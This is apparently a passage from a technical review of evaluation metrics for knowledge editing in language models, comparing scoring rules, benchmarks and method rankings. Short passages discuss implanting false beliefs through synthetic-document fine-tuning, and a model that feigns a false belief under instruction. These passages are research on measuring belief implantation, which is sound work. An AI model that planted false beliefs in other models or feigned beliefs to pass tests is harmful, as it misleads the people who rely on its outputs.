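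Gu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to residues that conflicting edits leave in the model. The experiment can't separate this effect from the general damage that many edits cause. By the end of the third round, each model had received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and earlier experiments showed that long sequences of edits can damage a model even when they never edit the same fact twice. To test this, a control model could receive 2,000 edits to unrelated facts and then the first-round edits. If its choice rate fell just as far, the conflict between old and new targets would not be the cause.

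Lasting damage alone doesn't explain some of the third-round results either. With a passage supporting a third answer, AlphaEdit did better in the third round (60.8%) than in the first (53.6%). With an unrelated passage, its third-round rate was 64.6%, higher than the 56.8% without any passage.

The low second-round figures for RLEdit and UltraEdit are also hard to interpret. The targets in that round were false, and the unedited model may have chosen them less than 8% of the time. Without the unedited model's rate or generation scores for the later rounds, a low figure could mean either surface compliance or a failed edit.

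### What a choice reveals about memory

The argument for treating the choice as a test of memory is that an edit trains the model to produce a specific answer, while choosing requires it to compare that answer with another. If the new answer had replaced the old one throughout the model, both tasks should favour it. UltraEdit comes closest to supporting this argument. Its edits made the model write the new answer much more often but barely changed its choices, so they seem to have had little effect on whatever the model uses to choose between answers.

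Unedited models also sometimes generate one answer and choose another. The original answer is by definition what the unedited model generates, yet that model preferred the other option in 33.7% of cases. The reasoning that calls an edited model surface compliant for such a mismatch would also imply that the unedited model is surface compliant with its own memory on about a third of the facts.

The new answers in zsRE are mostly true, so the model may recognize a correct name that it couldn't produce. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, tested this directly by offering models their own wrong answers beside the correct ones. All the reasoning models in the test could reject their mistakes. An edited model can therefore choose the new answer because it could already recognize it before the edit, so the increase in how often it chooses that answer, compared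 with the unedited model, is more informative than the final percentage.

The unedited model generated the new answer on 18.1% of the questions in the first table, which is a further reason for caution. Gu and colleagues selected facts on which the original and new answers differ, so an unedited model that always repeated its original answer would never generate the new one. Either they collected the original answers with a different prompt, or many of those answers were unstable before any edit.

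#### Order and damage

Multiple-choice tests can also measure a model's preference for a particular letter. The printed prompts always list the original answer first, so a model that favours the letter A would seem to favour the original answer. Gu and colleagues checked for this with three versions of the prompt, each in both orders. With two options, the unedited model chose the new answer 40.7% of the time when it came first and 38.4% when it came second. With three options, the order again made little difference (50.0% and 51.3%).

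That is reassuring about the unedited model, but they don't report the same check after editing, when the model may behave differently. Suppose an edited model can give the new answer to 80% of the questions but replies "A" to half of all prompts regardless of the options. It would select the new answer only 40% of the time if that answer were option B, which is close to RLEdit's result, and 90% of the time if it were option A. Running each question in both orders on the edited model would show whether the order affects the result, and would take little extra work.

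General damage to the model can push the results in either direction. If a quarter of the edited model's replies became random, a rate of 33.7% would rise to 37.8% without the model learning anything, slightly more than UltraEdit's 37.3%. Random replies can't explain AlphaEdit's 79.4%, because they would move the rate towards 50%. But AlphaEdit also damaged the model's other abilities, and scores on MMLU and other standard tests fell steadily as the number of edits grew towards 20,000.

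Damage to the model could also explain some of the uncertain replies. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* includes an edit about whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. The edit had perfect scores for success and specificity, yet the model then contradicted itself about his teammate Stephen Curry, saying Curry had won a championship for Toronto. A model damaged in this way could be uncertain about many facts, whether or not it retains the original answers.

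#### When both answers seem right

A forced choice can't detect a model that accepts both answers. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), models whose facts were updated through continued fine-tuning generated the new answer but could still verify both the old and the new one as correct. SA-MCQ would record one letter, or perhaps "uncertain", for such a model. Asking about each answer separately, as in a true-or-false test, would show that the model still accepts both.

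Choosing the new answer also doesn't prove that the model has adopted it. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports tests of a false claim about honey spoiling. A model instructed to pretend that the claim was true scored 100% on all four measures of belief, two of which were multiple-choice, even though the instruction hadn't changed its weights. This shows that a model can select an answer without having stored it as a fact, but the result matters less for SA-MCQ without a passage, since its prompt doesn't ask the model to pretend.

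The evidence also covers a narrow range of models and facts. Gu and colleagues used one dataset and two fairly small models, partly because RLEdit needed almost 80 gigabytes of memory for a model with 8 billion parameters. Since the edits mostly correct mistakes, the surviving "original answer" is often a poor guess like "Aubert". An edit that contradicts a fact the model reliably gets right could leave much more of the original answer behind.

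### Belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use a wider set of tests to measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one from ordinary training. The first of their three criteria is generality, which means that the model applies the fact in related tasks. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, should account for the higher temperature when it estimates a bakery's budget for oven maintenance. The second is robustness, which means that the fact survives scrutiny, including a four-turn debate with another model that argues against it. The third concerns internal representations. A probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true from false statements using the model's internal states, should classify the new statement as true and the original as false.

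Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often installing one aspect of a fact without the rest. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true worked much better by all three criteria, except on claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. In a smaller model, however, a stricter probe trained partly on implanted facts could still distinguish most of the false ones from true statements. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because each fact came as a story several paragraphs long, which they had to split into single-sentence edits, some with long and awkward subjects. Generating more versions of each edit didn't consistently help. The result is good evidence against using AlphaEdit to implant a detailed story, but weaker evidence about how completely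 it replaces a single short answer.

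## Whether different tests agree, and which ones papers report

If a stricter test lowered every method's score by the same amount, published scores would be too high but would still identify the best method. In Gu and colleagues' tests of three methods on Llama 3, AlphaEdit came first, RLEdit second and UltraEdit third under teacher forcing, free generation, the LLM judge, the log-likelihood margin and the choice between two answers. But in Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, WISE and GRACE fell from second and third place to the last two places when the model answered freely.

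### The same edits under three metrics

Pohl and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric changes how editing methods rank. They compared MEMIT with three other ways of giving new facts to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. An in-context editor puts all the new facts in the prompt, and a context retriever adds only the four that most resemble the question.

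They made 16 edits at a time and used 2,048 records from each of four datasets. On CounterFact they could apply three metrics: the pairwise criterion, the teacher-forced match ratio, and a string match, which counts a success if the expected answer appears anywhere in the next 20 generated tokens. These are the results for GPT-J, in percent:

| Method | Pairwise | Teacher forcing | String match |
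|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| Context retriever | 80.0 | 36.5 | 50.5 |
| In-context editor | 79.4 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| MEMIT | 86.6 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| LoRA | 68.8 | 35.6 | 44.2 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four methods under the pairwise criterion, last under teacher forcing and third under string matching. It ranks the same on GPT-2 XL. Pohl and colleagues write that MEMIT does worst under both alternatives, but in their tables LoRA scores lower under string matching. They conclude that the pairwise criterion, which MEMIT's developers introduced, appears to favour MEMIT.

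Part of the reversal may arise because the two metrics give different weight to installing new facts and to protecting old ones, as well as differing in strictness. The scores seem to pool tests of the new answer with tests of facts that should stay the same. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 59.6% under the pairwise criterion here, whereas in Meng and colleagues' results it preferred the new answer on only 22.2% of the edit prompts. An in-context editor puts up to 16 false statements before every question, including those about neighbouring subjects, so a model that copies from its prompt could prefer the wrong answer for a neighbour. This would lower the pairwise score but barely change the teacher-forcing score, because the unedited model already fails most of the tests under teacher forcing.

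On MQuAKE, whose questions combine several facts, the ranking of the two prompt-based editors depends on the metric. On GPT-2 XL, the in-context editor leads the context retriever by 33.4% to 31.8% under teacher forcing, but the context retriever leads by 32.5% to 20.8% under string matching. On GPT-J, MEMIT scores barely higher than the unedited model under teacher forcing (21.1% against 20.4%) but about three times as high under string matching (15.3% against 5.0%).

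On RippleEdits, a dataset about the consequences of an edit, unedited GPT-J scores lowest under teacher forcing, at 35.3%, and the in-context editor scores highest, at 62.6%. Under string matching, the unedited model scores highest, at 54.3%. The dataset includes some questions that test whether the model still remembers other facts, but only those that the unedited model passes.

The rankings on zsRE change much less between metrics. On GPT-J, the in-context editor and LoRA are the top two under both available metrics, and only the context retriever and MEMIT, which are about a point apart, swap places.

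#### Errors in the string match

String matching scores what the model writes, but it can accept an answer for the wrong reason. In one test, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about De Gasperi's career in the Italian parliament and then said that he was born in Rome. String matching counted this as a success.

Longer outputs leave more room for false matches. Pohl and colleagues had people check 200 examples, three quarters of them chosen because a match appeared only in the second half of a 64-token output. False matches became more common beyond about 30 tokens. On GPT-J, the context retriever gained on the in-context editor as outputs grew longer, probably because it produced more false matches. Where outputs are cut off can therefore be enough to affect which method looks better.

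An LLM judge helped only if it was strong enough. With outputs of 24 tokens, string matching agreed with the human raters on 88% to 92% of examples, depending on the dataset. When the judge was Qwen2.5 32B, it agreed with them on 90% to 96%, but Mistral 7B agreed on only 63% to 76%.

### How many edits at once

The number of simultaneous edits also changes the ranking, even when the metric stays the same. The next table gives the teacher-forced scores, in percent, that Pohl and colleagues measured for GPT-J on zsRE.

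| Edits at once | Context retriever | In-context editor | LoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 76.3 | 72.6 |
| 16 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| 64 | 73.3 | 77.1 | 75.7 | 73.1 |
| 512 | 74.1 | 54.9 | not reported | 73.8 |
| 2,048 | 74.6 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 73.5 |

LoRA scores highest for a single edit, the in-context editor for 16 or 64 edits, and the context retriever for 2,048. The in-context editor's score drops sharply at 512 edits because the program cuts off any facts that exceed the prompt's maximum length. MEMIT never scores highest, but its score hardly changes as the number of edits grows.

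LoRA's settings also matter. Pohl and colleagues tuned them for batches of 16, and LoRA's score on GPT-2 XL drops from 75.0% for one edit to 3.7% for 64. A paper that tested only single edits on that model would have ranked LoRA first.

Pohl and colleagues chose these two models partly because MEMIT's developers had published settings only for them. Both are small and old, so the rankings may not carry over to current models. The results still show that a ranking can depend on choices that summary tables often leave out.

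### Editing only verified mistakes

*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* changed the questions to make the test harder. Its benchmark, HalluEditBench, contains only questions that the model answered wrongly before the edit, so efficacy before editing is 0%. The developers took 143,557 facts from Wikidata, removed those with more than one right answer, turned the rest into questions and compared the models' answers with the facts. Each of three models made between 12,619 and 14,366 mistakes, and the developers sampled about 2,000 of these per model.

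The HalluEditBench paper first ran the usual test on Llama 2 for comparison. On zsRE, the unedited model scored 37.5%, MEMIT 95.9%, ROME 96.9% and FT-M almost 100%. On HalluEditBench, FT-M's efficacy was only about 60% on Llama 2 and Mistral, and MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount. FT-M had beaten ROME and MEMIT in the usual test but generally scored below both on HalluEditBench, where the order from worst to best was roughly FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, in-context editing and GRACE.

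The paper attributes the inflated scores to questions that the model could already answer. A short calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Suppose FT-M corrects 60% of mistakes and never spoils a right answer. On a dataset where the model starts at 37.5%, it should then reach

37.5% + 0.60 × 62.5% = 75%

The usual test gave almost 100%. If the mistakes in the two datasets are equally hard to correct, prior knowledge would therefore account for about 15 of the 40 points. The scoring rule may explain much of the rest. The usual scores follow the setting of *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe that survey's convention as token-by-token matching under teacher forcing.

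FT-M's result of about 60% is also close to the 61.1% it scored on the same Llama 2 model under WILD, the free-generation protocol. However, GRACE ranks at the top for efficacy on HalluEditBench and at the bottom under WILD, where it scored 1.2%, although both tests aim to be realistic. This is probably because HalluEditBench measures efficacy with the exact question used for the edit, which should match GRACE's stored entry, while WILD adds an instruction.

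GRACE did badly on the other measures in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*. Its generalization scores fell below those of the unedited models on every type of question, including rewordings, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. If those questions had missed the stored entries, the scores should have stayed the same. GRACE also had the lowest specificity on Llama 2. HalluEditBench measures specificity with other questions about the edited subject, such as the capital of Trinidad and Tobago after an edit to its highest point. The stored entries probably match some of these questions and supply the wrong output. Yang and colleagues found no such damage on unrelated questions, so specificity scores also depend on which questions are used.

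The unedited models answered some rewordings correctly even though they had failed the original wording, so some of these mistakes, like some of those in QAEdit, were probably not answers the models gave consistently.

### Longer texts and medical facts

A user may want a model to write a whole article, not just give a name. In 2024, *Long-form evaluation of model editing* tested edited models on longer text by having them write two passages, one about the edited subject and one about something closely related to it. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the second passage is about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park beside the tower. If the edit succeeded, the first passage should reflect it and the second should not contradict it.

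Volunteers rated passages from 12 records on seven-point scales. They preferred the unedited model's passages to the ROME model's on nearly every measure except whether the text reflected the edit and whether it stayed on topic. A smaller model, trained mostly on examples that GPT-4 had rated, predicted such ratings for 300 edits. These automatic ratings had little or no correlation with the usual short-answer scores. ROME and MEMIT often did best on short answers, but their long texts more often contradicted facts that the edit should have left unchanged.

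Some of this disagreement is expected, because the long-text ratings cover naturalness and consistency, which short-answer scores were never meant to measure. Also, if nearly every edit passes the short-answer test, its scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. The result is stronger evidence that short-answer scores are incomplete than that they measure the edited answer incorrectly.

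In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in medicine, where editing short answers into a model often produced superficial updates that generalized poorly. Efficacy and generalization both improved when the edit target was an explanation the model had generated.

### The same faults in specificity scores

In their paper on specificity tests, Liu and colleagues point out that the same scoring rules cause the same faults there.

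One edit changes Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If the edited model is then asked where a colleague in Illinois works and answers "Harvard", a pairwise specificity test still counts the colleague's fact as preserved, as long as the model ranks "Illinois" above "Massachusetts". This is the Millikan problem in reverse, since the test again compares only two answers.

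Requiring the exact reference answer has the opposite fault of being too strict. Even on zsRE questions where Llama 3's own answer agreed with the dataset, the unedited model matched the whole reference answer only 0.5% of the time. Because the score starts so low, it can barely fall when an edit does damage.

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answer and instead measuring how much editing changes the model's output probabilities. They also found that existing scores change only slightly when a method strengthens the term that protects other facts.

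Measuring specificity against a reference answer can mislead. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods after 2,000 zsRE edits. The unedited model correctly predicted about 41.5% of the answer tokens on unrelated questions. After edits with UnKE, one of these methods, this rose to 49.9%, because 11.3% of the predictions changed from wrong to right and only 3.0% from right to wrong. A perfectly preserved model would have stayed at 41.5%, so UnKE's higher specificity score came from changing the model more. The score may have risen because the edits taught the model to answer in the dataset's short format.

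But separating the two kinds of change doesn't favour Cai and colleagues' own method, EngramEdit, which turned 5.3% of the predictions from right to wrong, more than UnKE or constrained fine-tuning (0.6%).

### What recent papers report

A few papers from 2026 illustrate current practice, though they are not a complete survey. EngramEdit, from October, edits a newer kind of model that looks up learned vectors for short sequences of tokens. Cai and colleagues store a correction for each affected sequence and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They use the pairwise criterion, averaged over tokens, on CounterFact and the teacher-forced match ratio on zsRE, and they call both measures efficacy.

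They score freely generated answers only on MQuAKE, where each question combines two to four facts. The model either answers directly or reasons step by step first, and its final answer must match the expected one or an accepted alternative name. The next table compares these results with efficacy, in percent. The MQuAKE figures combine the paper's separate results for questions of different lengths.

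| Method | CounterFact efficacy | zsRE efficacy | MQuAKE, direct | MQuAKE, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.9 | 76.7 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| UnKE | 84.5 | 86.9 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 85.1 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.3 | 6.0 | 25.2 |

On CounterFact, MoEEdit trails EngramEdit by only 0.4 points. On questions that require reasoning with the edited facts, accuracy is 0.4% with MoEEdit and 25.2% with EngramEdit. MoEEdit also scores higher than fine-tuning on both efficacy metrics but lower on both MQuAKE metrics. Combining facts is harder than recalling one, so the drop reflects both the harder task and the change of metric. Scoring free-form answers to questions about single edited facts would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include that test.

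In another experiment, Cai and colleagues switched off the stored corrections for a fact and ran the model again. On average, the model then preferred the original answer to the new one. So the original answer remains available in the model, as EngramEdit's design would suggest, even though the method has an efficacy of 99.5%.

The July paper on Moir, a technique for protecting a model's other abilities during editing, reports both kinds of score for the same edits. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Kwon and colleagues measured the following with the standard protection, in percent:

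| Prompt | Pairwise | Teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 96.1 | 83.0 |
| Rewording | 83.1 | 44.3 |

On rewordings, the pairwise score is nearly twice the teacher-forced score, even though teacher-forced scoring gives partial credit. Kwon and colleagues build their overall editing score from the teacher-forced results, which is the stricter choice here. One of the overall score's five components uses generated answers to test whether the model can apply the edited fact elsewhere.

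Their tests for damage are more demanding. To measure coding ability, they run the programs that the edited model writes, and in mathematics they require the exact final answer. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 79.9% with Moir and 10.9% with the standard protection. The model had to produce these answers by itself, while the main scores for the edited facts are computed with the earlier tokens supplied.

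*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, from June, also uses the pairwise criterion on CounterFact. By contrast, the papers on LocFT-BF and CrispEdit test free generation, as does *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*.

### Comparability and cost

The main argument for keeping the old metrics is that they let researchers compare a new method with earlier ones. Kwon and colleagues say they follow the protocols and prompt templates of existing libraries for reproducibility. A team that invents its own test can't use published results as a baseline, and readers may suspect that the team chose the test to suit its method.

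Teacher forcing is also faster than free generation and far faster than an LLM judge, and the time saved adds up when researchers tune a method over many runs.

However, scores are less comparable than they look. Two papers can both report efficacy on zsRE but differ in the number of simultaneous edits, and in Pohl and colleagues' tests that difference was enough to change which method did best. Within a single table, efficacies of 99.5% on CounterFact and 97.3% on zsRE can come from different scoring rules. Even comparable scores are of limited use if the methods would rank differently when judged by the answers users would see.

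A paper can report two metrics side by side, as the results for Moir show, and adding free generation to a final experiment would take minutes. The older, faster score would still allow comparison with earlier work. Researchers could also keep using the faster test during tuning, after checking on a small sample that it ranks the settings in the same order as free generation. If the orders differ as much as they did for MEMIT on CounterFact, tuning on the faster test could select settings that make the model's actual answers worse.
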